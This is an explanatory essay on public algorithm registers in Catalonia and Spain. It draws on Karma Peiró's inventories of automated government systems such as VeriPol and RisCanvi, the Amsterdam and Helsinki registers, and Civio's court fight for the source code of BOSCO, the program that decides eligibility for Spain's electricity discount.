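# Karma Peiró's case for public algorithm registers in Catalonia and Spain

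## Peiró's inventories of automated decisions, 2019–2020

An algorithm register is a public list in which an administration describes, in a standard form, each automated system it uses. The Catalan journalist Karma Peiró compiled two inventories of such systems without an official list to consult, one for Spain in 2019 and one for Catalonia in January 2020. The systems they describe include software that helps to calculate unemployment benefits, screen complaints to the police and assess prisoners who ask for leave.

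Peiró has specialised in information and communication technologies since 1995. CTG UAlbany's *Karma Peiró*, a profile from a research centre at the University at Albany, lists her as executive director of the Visualization for Transparency Foundation, which promotes open data to hold public bodies to account. It also lists her as a member of the advisory council of Catalonia's observatory of AI ethics and of the ethics committee of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya. A second profile, the Government of Catalonia's *Karma Peiró*, mentions Algorights, a network that promotes human rights in artificial intelligence. By 2019 she also sat on Barcelona City Council's advisory council for transparency, so she was familiar with public administration, but she had no power to make it answer her questions.

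A made-up example explains some terms used from here on. A town council gives out grants for school meals. A family fills in a form, and a program adds points for low income and for each child, then places the family above or below the line for a grant. The program is an automated decision system, meaning software that makes an administrative decision or produces a score or recommendation on which an official relies. Such a system may use fixed rules, as here, or machine learning, where the software derives its rules from past cases. Its source code is the text that determines exactly what it does, including the income at which a family stops earning points. If the council has to put information about the program on its website without being asked, that is proactive publication (*publicidad activa* in Spanish law). A mother whose application failed, or a journalist, uses the right of access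 when she asks for information that the council holds.

Spanish law already contained both of these in 2020. Calatayud (2020) found in *Spain*, a country chapter for the non-governmental organisation AlgorithmWatch, that public bodies still volunteered very little about their automated systems and were reluctant to release more on request. Anyone who wanted an overview had to compile it from outside those bodies.

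### The Spain chapter of 2019

A year earlier, Peiró had described thirteen cases in *Spain*, her chapter for AlgorithmWatch's report *Automating Society*. She says little about how she compiled them, but notes that many are announcements of what artificial intelligence might do and that too little time had passed to check the results. The cases include researchers mapping weeds, a bank looking for card fraud and a master's student searching for hate speech on Twitter. Only some of the thirteen are systems that a public administration runs.

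One of those belongs to the Spanish public employment service, SEPE, whose software calculates how much benefit an unemployed person receives and decides who gets which job offers, interviews and training places. Peiró reports that the number of people receiving benefits for long-term unemployment had fallen by more than half in eight years, and that it was unclear how much the system had contributed. Part of the trouble was that incompatible software ran side by side, so one mistake in one field of a spreadsheet or database could make a substantial difference. But the fall could have many other causes, and the entry doesn't include enough evidence to confirm or rule out the suspicion it raises about the system.

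The VeriPol program estimated the probability that a robbery complaint made to the National Police was false. Its developers trained it on true and false complaints, from which it learned the features that distinguish them, and tested it on more than a thousand reports from 2015. The police claimed that it was right 91% of the time, 15% better than expert officers, with 7.3% false negatives and 9.7% false positives.

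What those figures would mean in a police station depends on something Peiró does not give, the share of ordinary complaints that are false. Read the two error figures as rates, so that the program misses 7.3% of false complaints and wrongly flags 9.7% of genuine ones, and suppose that one complaint in ten is false. Of 1,000 complaints, 100 are then false, and the program catches about 93 of them. It also flags about 87 of the 900 genuine ones. Nearly half of the people under suspicion would be telling the truth. If half of all complaints were false, the same program would be wrong about roughly one flagged person in ten. (Both shares are invented, to show how much hangs on them.)

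These figures date from 2019. Two years after VeriPol's launch in 2018, it was still unclear whether the program worked as intended, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*. The police stopped using it in October 2024, the Madrid newsroom Civio reported in *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol, its star AI* (2025). The Ministry of the Interior explained that the tool lacks validity in judicial proceedings, but this explanation neither confirms nor withdraws the 91% figure.

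The third important entry is RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons use to estimate the risk that an inmate will offend again. Peiró gave it two short paragraphs in 2019. She wrote that professionals make the actual decisions and sign them off, that the Catalan government had published a very positive evaluation of the tool's predictions, and that researchers, including the jurist Lucía Martínez Garay, urged caution.

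Peiró mentions neither registers nor BOSCO, the government software that checks whether a household qualifies for the subsidised electricity tariff, in this chapter. More surprisingly, she also omits VioGén, which estimates the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. According to Calatayud, police forces had been using it since 2007.

### The Catalan report of 2020

Peiró's second inventory fills chapter 2 of *Intel·ligència artificial* (2020), a report by the Autoritat Catalana de Protecció de Dades, Catalonia's data protection regulator. The legal analysis and final recommendations are the Authority's. Peiró drew on about thirty academics, entrepreneurs and professionals and collected more than fifty examples in ten fields, including health, justice, banking and computer vision. She calls the result a sample, far from exhaustive. She judged that companies were well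 ahead and that the public administration still had a long way to go.

The public-sector examples vary considerably. In 2014 the Catalan employment service automated its assessment of bids for training subsidies, for which three or four hundred training bodies compete. The sums can reach €50 million. Staff used to enter every variable by hand, and automation cut the work from months to hours. The system used fixed rules, not machine learning. Barcelona's social services loaded 300,000 interview records into a machine-learning system that proposes a form of help for each new case. They had applied it in three of their forty centres and had commissioned an outside firm to audit it for bias. A secondary school in Badalona had used facial recognition for seven years to check that pupils had arrived, and stopped after the Authority opened an investigation.

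Peiró devotes a section to whether such software makes decisions or only supports them. All the experts she consulted told her that fully automated decisions occur only where nobody's life is at risk. In health, in the courts and in some school settings, the doctor, judge or teacher makes the final decision. But she also writes that when hundreds or thousands of people apply for a job, the software makes the first cut and the recruiter looks only at the remaining applicants. Where many people in the same circumstances apply for social aid, she writes, the automated system decides.

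RisCanvi is a good test of the distinction because she describes its procedure in detail. A University of Barcelona group built the tool for the Catalan Department of Justice. It combines 43 variables and had by then covered some 20,000 prisoners. If a prisoner asks for leave and the risk comes out high, staff get a red signal. According to Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who leads the group, the prisoner still goes out, but with daily monitoring, an electronic bracelet or contact with a relative. A treatment board validates every result. It may keep, raise or lower the risk level, and must justify any change with evidence.

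People therefore make the decisions, but Peiró gives no figure for how often they disagree with RisCanvi. For VioGén, Calatayud cites a 2014 study which found that police officers left the program's risk level unchanged in 95% of cases. The program may usually be right, or officers with little training in domestic violence may defer to it, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which. Still, a board that has to justify every departure from the score, but not agreement with it, has a reason to agree.

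The definition of an automated decision also determines what would go on a public list. The Authority's glossary defines an automated decision algorithm as one that decides without any human intervention. That definition would exclude both RisCanvi and the Barcelona tool, although residents might want to know about such systems.

Peiró wrote in 2020 that no research had yet shown RisCanvi or its counterpart for young offenders to have biases harmful to inmates. In *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, a volume she coordinated, Martínez Garay assesses RisCanvi, VioGén and VeriPol from a human-rights perspective.

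### Risks, dilemmas and remedies

Bias takes up most of Peiró's section on risks. Her best example dates from the 1980s, when the vice-dean of St George's, a London medical school, wrote a program that imitated past decisions on applicants. Its marks matched those of the human assessors in 90–95% of cases, but this agreement was poor protection against bias because the assessors were biased themselves. The program shut out some sixty people a year for having non-European surnames or being women, and the school took four years to notice the lack of diversity.

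Peiró's other major concern is the black box, a system in which nobody can reconstruct how the data led to the result. She treats "explainability" and "algorithmic transparency" as the same thing here. In its wider sense, algorithmic transparency also means disclosing that a system is in use, what it is for and what data it takes, but in 2020 she concentrates on how it reaches its results. She cites the Oxford researcher Sandra Wachter, who expects owners of algorithms, including governments and police, to resist publishing their formulas. As a way around this, Wachter proposes letting people ask what would have changed the outcome, such as whether the bank would have granted the mortgage if their income had been €10,000 higher.

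Peiró lists bias, the lack of explanations and disagreement over who is responsible for a machine's errors among the unresolved dilemmas. She also quotes the computer scientist Núria Oliver, who says opacity is growing because companies protect their intellectual property, citizens lack the knowledge to follow an explanation, deep learning cannot be explained, and administrations do not give transparency the importance it deserves. Peiró ends by urging citizens to demand artificial intelligence that is open to audits and requests for explanation.

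That is a demand for disclosure, but she does not ask for a register, and neither do the fourteen experts she interviews on ethics. Several of them want algorithms to be inspected. Ramón López de Mántaras, an artificial intelligence researcher, would like the Generalitat, Catalonia's regional government, to have a body that certifies whether an algorithm is biased, at least where its decisions can do people significant harm. He compares this to the roadworthiness test for cars. Karina Gibert proposes audits after a malfunction. The roboticist Carme Torras suggests a permanently updated public portal with privacy tips, regulations and digital rights, but no list of systems. The political scientist Carles Ramió comes closest to asking for a register, though his concern is the scrutiny of each algorithm. He says that administrations that buy algorithms from private companies have to make those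 public too, and that experts and lawyers must be able to review any system that passes judgment on people.

The Autoritat Catalana de Protecció de Dades does not call for a register either. Its own recommendations advise organisations to assess the impact on people, prefer algorithms that outsiders can review, choose explainable ones where feasible and give clear information on the basic logic. These recommendations follow from the European data protection regulation, under which the duty to inform is owed to the people whose data the system processes, and not to a neighbour, reporter or councillor who has no data in it.

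The omission is understandable, because Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers only later in 2020, so nobody in the report had one to cite. But the proposed remedies are all limited, because people can ask for an explanation only if they know that software played a part, and auditors need to know what there is to audit. Carlos Castillo, who studies algorithmic discrimination, told Peiró that individuals have very few tools for finding out whether a biased algorithm is behind a result.

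### What an inventory from outside can establish

Peiró could establish that a system existed, roughly what it was for and who was responsible for it. This information is useful because administrations volunteer so little. Once a system has been identified, researchers can study it, and residents who want to use their right of access know what to ask for.

She could establish much less about whether the systems worked. Her figures come largely from the people who built, bought or ran them, such as the police for VeriPol and the head of the development team for RisCanvi. In one entry, she writes that the Catalan justice system uses facial recognition to tell whether someone is lying in child custody cases. Her source is Meritxell Bassolas, who handles technology transfer at a computer vision centre. When Peiró asks whether the algorithm can fail, Bassolas shakes her head and says that the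 technique has been in use for about ten years. The entry gives no error rate and doesn't name the court or the system, so readers have little way to assess the claim.

The inventories also could not be complete, as the absence of VioGén from the 2019 chapter shows. No journalist can prove that fifty examples are the only ones. An administration that publishes a list of its own systems makes a claim that others can show to be wrong. Small errors are also harder to catch without an official record to check against. Peiró, for example, dates the start of RisCanvi to 2010 in one inventory and to 2009 in the other.

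Inventories also go out of date. Anyone reading the 2019 chapter today will find VeriPol described as a new police tool with an accuracy of 91%, but won't learn that the police have since dropped it, as they told Civio. An official register would go out of date too unless someone were responsible for updating it.

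## The Amsterdam and Helsinki registers and Peiró's argument, from 2020

On 28 September 2020, eight months after Peiró's Catalan inventory came out, Amsterdam and Helsinki put the first city registers of algorithms online. The cities worked with Saidot, a Finnish company, and Amsterdam Smart City announced the launch with a white paper meant to help other governments do the same. Both registers were test versions. Johnson reported in *Amsterdam and Helsinki launch algorithm registries to bring transparency to public deployments* that Amsterdam's contained only a handful of algorithms and that the city planned to add all the others after collecting feedback.

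The two cities gave different reasons for publishing their registers. Amsterdam's deputy mayor, Touria Meliani, wrote on Twitter that everybody has a right to know which algorithms the city uses and how they work, according to *Amsterdam and Helsinki Launch Algorithm and AI Register*. Helsinki's mayor, Jan Vapaavuori, said the city was proud to tell everyone how it uses artificial intelligence, according to Good News Finland's *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch world’s first open AI registers*. Of these two reasons, only the right to know requires a city to list even the systems it would rather not discuss.

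IDC Online's *¿Inteligencia artificial registrable?* (2020) lists the kinds of system the two cities were using at the end of that year: chatbots, automated parking control, tools for analysing public space, library catalogue software, and a program that estimates how likely someone is to be illegally letting a home to tourists. Not all of these are automated decision systems. A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours makes no decisions about people, but a high score for illegal letting could lead to an inspection.

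### What a parking entry can tell a driver

Visitors to the registers can read a short overview of a system or open a more detailed description. The entries explain why and how the city uses the algorithm, whom it affects, what data it uses and how it processes them, how the city prevents discrimination, and how much human oversight there is. According to TechHQ's *How AI can provide transparency in the city*, they also list the training data, the checks for bias and other risks, and the name, department and contact details of the person responsible. Residents can also send feedback.

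A simplified, made-up parking control system is a good example to test these fields on. A car with a camera drives down a street and reads number plates. A program checks each plate against the permits and paid parking sessions. If it finds no match, an inspector looks at the photograph and decides whether to issue a fine. One driver has paid but mistyped one character of her plate in the payment app, and she receives a fine.

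She learns from the purpose field that the city uses software to find unpaid parking, and from the field on people affected that the software checks every parked car, not just suspicious ones. The data field is more useful because it shows that the program compares the photographed plate with payment records, so she can now guess what went wrong. She may be able to confirm from the description of the processing that a plate without a match goes to an inspector, and from the oversight field that a person made the final decision. She also has the name of someone to write to.

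She still doesn't know whether the program requires an exact match or tolerates one wrong character. The source code would show this, but a general description could easily leave it out. Nor does she know how often the camera misreads plates, or how often inspectors reject what the program sends them. To use invented figures, suppose the cars scan 20,000 plates a day and misread one in 200. Those 100 misread plates could lead to anywhere from zero to 100 wrongful fines a day, depending on how carefully the inspectors check. A city could publish its error rates under risks, but none of the fields in the launch reports is specifically for them.

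The entry also can't explain the decision in her case, because it describes only the system. She needs the city to answer her letter for that. She is still better off than the people in Peiró's inventories, who often couldn't have known there was a program to ask about.

### Peiró's premises

Peiró doesn't mention the registers when she writes about Amsterdam and Helsinki. *Smart, sustainable and ethical cities*, an article she wrote for the magazine Barcelona Metròpolis after July 2022, mentions an Amsterdam system that sorts residents' complaints and a Helsinki chatbot that helps with parking. She took both examples from a 2019 study, which predates the registers. The article is a broad look at smart cities, so the omission is weak evidence of what she thinks of the registers. But she doesn't say there or in her inventories what a register should list, who should keep it or whether it should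 be compulsory.

These texts do contain premises from which one can build a case for registers. In January 2020, at the end of her chapter for the Autoritat Catalana de Protecció de Dades, Peiró wrote that trust is a pillar of relations between people and institutions, and that people were handing over more and more of their lives to digital services. She thought that trust had been declining, especially since the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that illegally handled the data of fifty million people. She described transparency as a popular word with little substance behind it. She used Núria Oliver's definition, which is that a system is transparent when a non-expert can observe it, understand it and know how it works.

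The article in Barcelona Metròpolis adds three premises. Peiró expected artificial intelligence to spread invisibly through cities before long, and warned that people could lose faith in their institutions if it led to serious mistakes. She found that government in particular lacked data skills, so very few people knew how to use the technology and even fewer knew how to control it. She wanted citizens to take part while a system is still an idea, because that does more good than consulting them after it has been designed.

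The argument for a register also needs the premise that residents can't question or help shape a system they have never heard of. Even then, some of the premises support a register better than others. If citizens should be involved from the start, a list of systems already in use reaches them too late. The registers help a little with this because, according to IDC Online, they also show whether a system is part of an experiment. Oliver's definition requires more than a register can provide, at least for deep learning, which she says cannot be explained.

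The appeal to trust is the weakest support for Peiró's case, because an administration can also win trust by publishing a flattering selection of information. Her article includes an example of how selective such information can be. She cites the Urban Artificial Intelligence Atlas, launched in July 2022, which covers 106 projects from 36 cities, or about three per city. One of them is MARIO, which sorts queries from Barcelona's residents. Municipal sources say that staff used to have to reassign half of the requests, and that the success rate is now above 85%. She also discusses the Barcelona social services tool from her 2020 inventory, which suggests forms of help to the more than 700 professionals who handle some 50,000 first visits a year, including cases of addiction and gender violence. She gives no success rate for that tool, although its mistakes could do far more harm.

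Carlos Castillo, one of the experts Peiró interviewed in 2020, came closest to proposing who should keep a list of algorithms. He told her that some Catalan public body, perhaps the data protection authority, should find a way to give citizens more information about the algorithms that make decisions. He mentioned that the French data protection regulator already takes an interest in such matters. His suggestion would make a body other than the administration using the software responsible for the information, whereas Amsterdam and Helsinki describe their own systems.

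The Spanish magazine La Marea (2025) is much more definite, calling for compulsory registration of every algorithm that makes decisions with a public impact, in public administration and in sectors such as health, education and social welfare. It points out that the European Union's AI regulation covers only "high-risk" systems, while many others affect people's rights and access to essential services. Its proposal is fuller than anything in Peiró's inventories or her later article, and it directly addresses the main weakness of the first registers.

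### Omissions, vague entries and missing readers

Amsterdam and Helsinki published their registers voluntarily and chose which systems to list first. A city with that choice can register its library software and chatbots but leave out the program that selects residents for investigation. An incomplete list may be worse than none, since readers may assume it is complete. The two cities did not list only harmless software, since they included the illegal-letting tool, and Amsterdam promised to add all its algorithms. But it is hard to hold a city to that promise if nobody outside it knows which algorithms it uses.

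A legal duty to register algorithms would help if it defined what to register by its effect on people, not by its technology. A law confined to machine learning would miss many systems with fixed rules, which is why the Generalitat's later register also covers deterministic algorithms with a significant impact, according to AOC's *The Government promotes the transparència of algorithms with a new public registry*. A legal duty wouldn't solve the problem of secrecy, because police forces will ask for exemptions, sometimes with good reason. One compromise would be to publish that a system exists and who is responsible for it, but withhold details that would help someone evade it. Outside inventories remain useful whether or not registration is compulsory, because a journalist who finds even one unregistered system has shown that the official list is incomplete.

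A complete register could still consist of entries too general to check. The entry "An official reviews the result" would be true whether an inspector studied each photograph or clicked through 500 an hour. Sometimes the vagueness isn't deliberate. The computer scientist Josep Domingo told Peiró in 2020 that whoever commissions an algorithm has only a vague idea of what it should do. He said an analyst turns this idea into a design and a programmer turns the design into software, with many imprecise instructions along the way, and the people who ordered it rarely check the finished product. If he is right, a department could fill in its register entry in good faith by describing the program it ordered, which may differ from the one it runs.

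Buying software from outside makes this harder. The political scientist Carles Ramió warned Peiró that private companies were bringing these systems into public administration, and asked how it could be transparent while it depended on them. He didn't think everyone needed to know the formula, as long as experts and lawyers could review the system. It seems sensible to give the public a description and give those reviewers enough access to test whether it is accurate, but a register provides only the description. La Marea notes that people who wanted to know how software decides which families in Spain get the subsidised electricity tariff had to take the case to the Supreme Court.

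A city official named Baron told Silicon Canals, "We don't expect all of Amsterdam to have a look," but said the thousands of people who work in the city's technology industry would understand the register. Baron also said that publishing it forces the city to be more careful about its own use of software, a benefit that doesn't depend on many people reading it. This is plausible, because someone who has to write down how the city prevents discrimination in a particular system may discover that nobody has looked into it. If Peiró is right that data skills in government are poor, such discoveries would probably be common.

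It is also an official's account of the official's own project, and the discipline probably depends on somebody being likely to notice a bad entry. Software developers could spot a technical absurdity, but they are less likely to depend on the system for benefits or housing, so they may not know which questions matter. A tenants' association or a legal aid lawyer would know, and one such reader could act for thousands of residents who never open the register. Castillo told Peiró that European data protection law lets associations file complaints. He suggested that women journalists who suspected LinkedIn of ranking them lower could pool their data and complain together, since no individual could show the pattern alone.

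A register can also lose track of systems that are no longer in use. An automated decision can affect a person long after the administration has stopped using the program. If the city deletes the entry along with the program, anyone who wants to challenge an old decision lacks the public information Peiró argued for. Keeping the entry, with the dates of use and the reason for stopping, would take very little work.

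### The Dutch national register

Amsterdam's officials expected others to join in. Baron thought that London, Barcelona or Berlin might soon present something similar, and Linda van de Fliert, who co-wrote the white paper, foresaw cooperation with Dutch provinces, the land registry, the water authorities and the police. The Netherlands now has a national register, where authorities disclose the algorithms they use, what each is for and what safeguards apply. NL Digital Government credits Amsterdam with inspiring it. It also cites the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, as a painful example of automated systems without adequate oversight. It presents the register as a way to win back public trust.

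A national register shows that algorithm registers are feasible beyond one or two enthusiastic cities. It is much harder to tell whether the register is close to complete, because counting its entries doesn't reveal how many systems the authorities have left out.

To measure completeness, someone would have to pick a sample of public bodies, find out from contracts and staff what software each one uses, and compare the results with the register. Suppose this check found 40 relevant systems in ten bodies, and the register listed 26 of them. Coverage would be 65%, but if the missing 14 included all the fraud detection systems, the register would be failing in the very area that the childcare benefits scandal exposed. The number of entries doesn't measure readership either. Counting visits would be a start, but it would be better to count how often people used an entry to request documents,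 challenge a decision or get a mistake corrected.

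## The BOSCO case and the limits of a register, 2018–2026

Spanish households on low incomes can get a discount on their electricity bills, known as the *bono social*. They apply to an electricity supplier, but since November 2017 a government computer program called BOSCO, rather than the supplier or an official, has worked out who qualifies. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government and whose newsroom later reported the end of VeriPol, spent seven years fighting for BOSCO's source code. Its case is a good test of how much people could have learned about BOSCO from a register entry.

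### How BOSCO decides

Spain's Supreme Court describes the scheme in the judgment that ended the case, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). "Vulnerable" consumers get a 35% discount and "severely vulnerable" ones get 50%. Many applicants qualify because their income is below a limit. The limit depends on household size and can rise if, for example, a member has a disability or is a victim of gender violence. Some groups, including large families and pensioners on the minimum retirement pension, qualify for the 35% discount whatever their income.

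The applicant sends a form and supporting documents to the supplier, which has five working days to enter the household's details into BOSCO. The program checks them against official records, including tax and Social Security data, without showing those records to the supplier. Within another five working days, the supplier sees whether the applicant meets the requirements, and it must follow this result and tell the applicant. A refused applicant is given no reasons but can complain to the consumer services. If BOSCO can't complete the check, the supplier rejects the application and passes on whatever explanation the program gives.

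BOSCO would count as an automated decision system even under the narrow definition in the Catalan data protection authority's glossary, because no official looks at the case before the result comes out. In November 2024, Spain's data protection agency similarly classified BOSCO's results as automated individual decisions under European law. In court, however, the government's lawyers called BOSCO an auxiliary tool.

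### A large family without a signature

Civio told the courts that BOSCO refused the discount to widows who were entitled to it, and that it demanded consent from large families that the law did not require. The judgment doesn't identify which rule caused the error for widows, but it quotes the rule for large families, so that error can be reconstructed with a made-up case.

A couple with three children applies for the ordinary discount. They earn well above the income limit, but it doesn't apply to large families. The father is working abroad and hasn't signed the consent that lets the ministry look up his data. Under the general rule in article 6 of the ministerial order on the discount, the supplier enters everyone's details and can't process the application unless every legally capable household member over 14 has consented. But the article's second paragraph says that, for large families,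 this procedure applies only to the check for the higher, "severely vulnerable" discount. Because the couple is applying for the ordinary one, nobody needs to check their income or obtain the father's consent, and they should get the 35% discount.

A program that requires consent from every large family applies the general rule and misses the exception. The application is held up for a signature the law doesn't require, and without it the family gets nothing. A programmer could cause this by checking for consent before checking the applicant's category. An official who misread the article might get a few dozen cases wrong, but BOSCO would repeat the mistake for every supplier in the country.

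It is much harder to say how many people lost money. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that 1.1 million people received the discount out of 5.5 million who could have, and that the previous government had expected 2.5 million. The foundation blamed the software, the complicated procedure and the lack of information about rejections. The figures don't separate these causes, and many of the 4.4 million people who didn't receive the discount may never have applied.

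Civio noticed the problem because it had built its own calculator. With the competition regulator, the CNMC, it launched a web tool in June 2018 that let people check whether they qualified and helped them apply, as reported in La Marea's *Una aplicación para que ninguna persona con derecho al bono social* (2018). Thousands of people used it. According to Valdivia (2022), writing with Civio's lawyer, some of them reported being refused after the tool had shown them as eligible.

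In effect, Civio had written its own version of BOSCO from the published rules. When the two disagreed, either program could be wrong, or the applicant might have entered information that contradicted official records. Civio needed to see how BOSCO worked to find out which.

### What the transparency council released

On 17 September 2018, Civio asked the ministry responsible for energy for BOSCO's technical specification, the results of its tests, the source code then in use, and any other document explaining how it worked. The ministry didn't reply, which counts as a refusal. In November, Civio complained to the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno, the state body that reviews such refusals.

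The ministry now gave its reasons, saying that disclosure would endanger national and public security, expose applicants' personal data and let others copy a program whose intellectual property belonged to the state. It also argued that source code was not public information, because a program was neither "content" nor a "document".

The council rejected the security argument in February 2019 because the ministry had barely explained it. It added that knowing a program's specification doesn't give anyone access to the personal data the program later processes. It ordered the ministry to release everything except the source code, because it accepted that copyright protected the code like a literary work.

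The ministry handed over a functional analysis, which set out what BOSCO did and how, and test cases, which listed situations an applicant might be in and the program's expected response to each. Civio has put both documents online, on its case page *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. Civio revealed the errors in 2019, the same year the council ordered the documents' release.

### Two defeats in court

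Civio went to court in June 2019 to obtain the code. A central administrative court ruled against it on 30 December 2021. The judge reasoned that a public body, not a program, makes the decision, and that a refused applicant can always challenge it legally. The court found that the two documents already showed how BOSCO worked and that it worked correctly, so the alleged errors had no basis.

That last step is weak because a specification shows how a program is meant to behave, and the program may not match it. The court also said that when BOSCO couldn't complete a check, the applicant was asked for more documents rather than refused. But the ministerial order, as the Supreme Court later quoted it, requires the supplier to reject the application in that situation.

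The government had better evidence on security than before. An official from the unit that runs BOSCO testified that an attacker could study the code for undiscovered flaws and use them to reach connected databases, which hold details of disability and gender violence. The national cryptology centre reported that revealing source code makes the vulnerabilities of any application more severe. The judge accepted this evidence and the copyright argument. Civio had asked, as a fallback, for only the part of the code that decides who qualifies, but the judge refused to consider this request because it had not been in the original claim.

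The Audiencia Nacional, the national court that heard the appeal, agreed on 30 April 2024 and ordered Civio to pay the costs. It held that copyright was enough to settle the matter, but also discussed the security risks. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) highlights one of them, that intruders might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

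### The judgment of 11 September 2025

The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in November 2024. By then the transparency council had changed its position on access to public algorithms, and it withdrew from defending its own 2019 decision, leaving the government's lawyers to continue without it.

The Supreme Court agreed with them that BOSCO is neither a regulation nor an administrative act, either of which would have been outside copyright. It also accepted the lower courts' finding that releasing the code carried some security risk. Civio still won, because under Spain's transparency law an exception to the right of access doesn't automatically justify a refusal. The authority has to weigh the likely harm against the public interest in disclosure, and the Audiencia Nacional had not done so.

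The court pointed out that copyright mainly exists to reward creators and let them recover their investment. That purpose matters little when the state writes a program because the law requires one and has no market to sell it in. On security, the cryptology centre's warning applied to "any" application. If that warning were enough to keep BOSCO's code secret, no public body would ever have to release code, and the legislature had not written the exception that way. The code also contained no personal data. Outside scrutiny might even make the program safer, and Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app, Radar COVID.

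The public interest on the other side was strong, because BOSCO decides on a social benefit for vulnerable people and gives no reasons when it refuses. The court concluded that a functional explanation from the administration was not enough, since only the code would make it possible to check exactly whether the program follows the law. It ordered the state to give Civio the code.

The court held only that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code, so each new request needs its own weighing of interests. Its copyright reasoning relied on the state having written BOSCO, and a private supplier whose business is selling software would have a stronger case against disclosure. The court also relied on the fact that no independent authority checked such programs, so a future government could point to a new supervisor and argue that the balance has changed.

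The court did not decide whether BOSCO had wrongly refused anyone, and it did not award anyone a missed discount. It also did not require the state to release the code to the public. It suggested that the administration could limit the copyright risk through measures such as forbidding the recipient to circulate the code or requiring confidentiality, but it imposed no such conditions in its final order. Under a strict confidentiality agreement, Civio could look for errors but might struggle to show anyone else the lines of code that caused them.

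### The code since the judgment

At the end of 2025 the government still hadn't handed over the code, according to Civio's annual management report. It is unclear whether it has done so since.

Civio has meanwhile turned to other systems. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) describes a €25,000 grant from the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports digital rights litigation. As of August 2026, Civio was preparing new access requests that rely on the BOSCO judgment, with social security and the public employment services among its priorities. It planned to record which administrations refused and why, then choose two or three cases to pursue. Peiró had listed the state employment service's software in her 2019 inventory.

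Galicia's regional government, the Xunta, has resisted disclosure even after the BOSCO judgment. It uses an AI system to match unemployed people with job offers, and Civio has gone to the regional high court to obtain the model. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Xunta and the Galician transparency commission were still refusing to release it. They cited unspecified security problems, which the Supreme Court had found inadequate in BOSCO's case, and said that publication would deprive them of their "return on investment". The second argument is an odd one for an employment service, which exists to help people find work, but it is stronger than the first because it treats a public system as a commercial product, for which copyright carries more weight.

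No statement by Peiró about BOSCO has come to light.

### Would a register have caught the error?

If the ministry had published a register entry for BOSCO in 2018, with the fields Amsterdam and Helsinki later used, it would have given the system's purpose as checking who qualifies for the discount and the people affected as everyone who applies. Under data, it would have listed income, household members and special circumstances. It would probably have described the processing as something like "the system compares the applicant's data with the legal requirements".

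That sentence would accurately describe a correct program and, as far as its writers knew, the faulty one too. None of the standard fields is designed to hold the conditions for each kind of applicant. A very thorough official might have written that all household members must consent, and a very thorough reader might have compared this with the second paragraph of article 6. This could happen, but a system of oversight should not depend on it.

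The field on human oversight would have been more useful, because an accurate entry would have stated that no official reviews a refusal before it reaches the applicant. That is a good reason to examine the program more closely. The rest of the entry would have added little, because the ministerial order already described the software's task and its two possible results. A register is more valuable for systems that no published rule mentions, provided that the administration lists them. El Salto's *Casi la mitad de los algoritmos del Gobierno Vasco* (2026) reports that the Basque Government's catalogue has 17 entries, but none for the systems its police use to score risk, and no documented audit of any system it lists.

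Civio didn't need the source code to find the known errors either, and had never seen it. It had its own calculator, complaints from people who had used it, and, from 2019, the functional analysis and test cases. The calculator was probably the most important, since it gave people a reason to visit and a result to compare with the official one, whereas few refused applicants would have looked for a register entry.

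Access to the code also lets people search for errors that nobody has complained about. For example, the specification might allow the discount for incomes "up to and including" the limit, but a programmer might have typed "less than". The program would then refuse a household exactly at the limit. The specification would not show the mistake, and the test cases would show it only if someone had thought to test that exact amount. Anyone who can read code could find it in the line that compares the household's income with the limit.

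Even so, the code wouldn't show how many households were affected, or whether the tax records it used were out of date. Civio would need figures on refusals and successful complaints to find that out. With machine learning, an auditor may learn even less from the code. The Barcelona social services tool in Peiró's 2020 inventory learned from past interviews, so an auditor would need the trained model and probably the data. That is why Civio is asking Galicia for the model.

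Attaching the specification and test cases to a register entry would reveal more than a general description and be easier than publishing the full code. The transparency council decided in 2019 that copyright in BOSCO's code did not cover the technical specification or the test results, and the ministry released both without a court order. A legal aid lawyer who knows article 6 could read a test case headed "large family, no consent" and see that the expected answer was wrong. Police systems would need exceptions because disclosure could help people evade them, but evasion is much less of a worry for a benefit with published rules.

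## Registers in Catalonia, Barcelona and the rest of Spain, 2022–2026

Peiró had no official list of systems in 2020. Anyone repeating her work in December 2026 could start with the Generalitat's register, which describes systems that the regional government and its public bodies use. For Barcelona, they would still have to find systems in planning documents, and for the central government they would depend largely on journalists, court cases and access requests.

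### The Generalitat's register

The register began with the Artificial Intelligence Commission. According to Administració Oberta de Catalunya (AOC), a government agreement of 27 February 2024 provided for the Commission to include senior officials from every department. AOC, the public consortium that provides digital services to Catalan administrations, also takes part. The Commission set up working groups on its most urgent tasks, including writing a guide to identifying and reducing the risks of AI across the Generalitat and defining what a register should contain.

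The Generalitat has since put the register online. It covers systems that officials built themselves, bought or obtained from outside bodies, and it lists each system's purpose, how it works, the data it uses and its possible risks. AOC counted 31 systems when it announced the register. No later count has been found, so it is unclear whether officials have added systems or corrected entries since.

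The Generalitat gives priority to systems that directly affect people and their fundamental rights. This order is sensible, but it means the list started out incomplete. A resident who can't find a program on the list can't tell whether the Generalitat doesn't use it, considers it unimportant or hasn't added it yet. A list of the departments that have finished reporting, with dates, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

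The register also seems to depend on the government's goodwill. Its only traceable basis is the work of the Commission, and the Catalan parliament passed up an obvious chance to give it a firmer one. *Ley 9/2025, de 13 de noviembre, de modificación de la Ley 26/2010* (2025), published in the BOE, Spain's official gazette, lets Catalan administrations offer services in an "anticipatory, predictive and automated" way, but the only register it requires is one of consents, not algorithms.

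Suppose the Generalitat's data show that a widow qualifies for a housing supplement she has never claimed. Under the new law, software may detect this and offer her the supplement, but only if she has already agreed to that particular service and the administration has told her about the profiling, the logic behind it and its possible consequences. The consent register then records her name, the service and the data involved. Other people can't use it to find out what software the administration runs.

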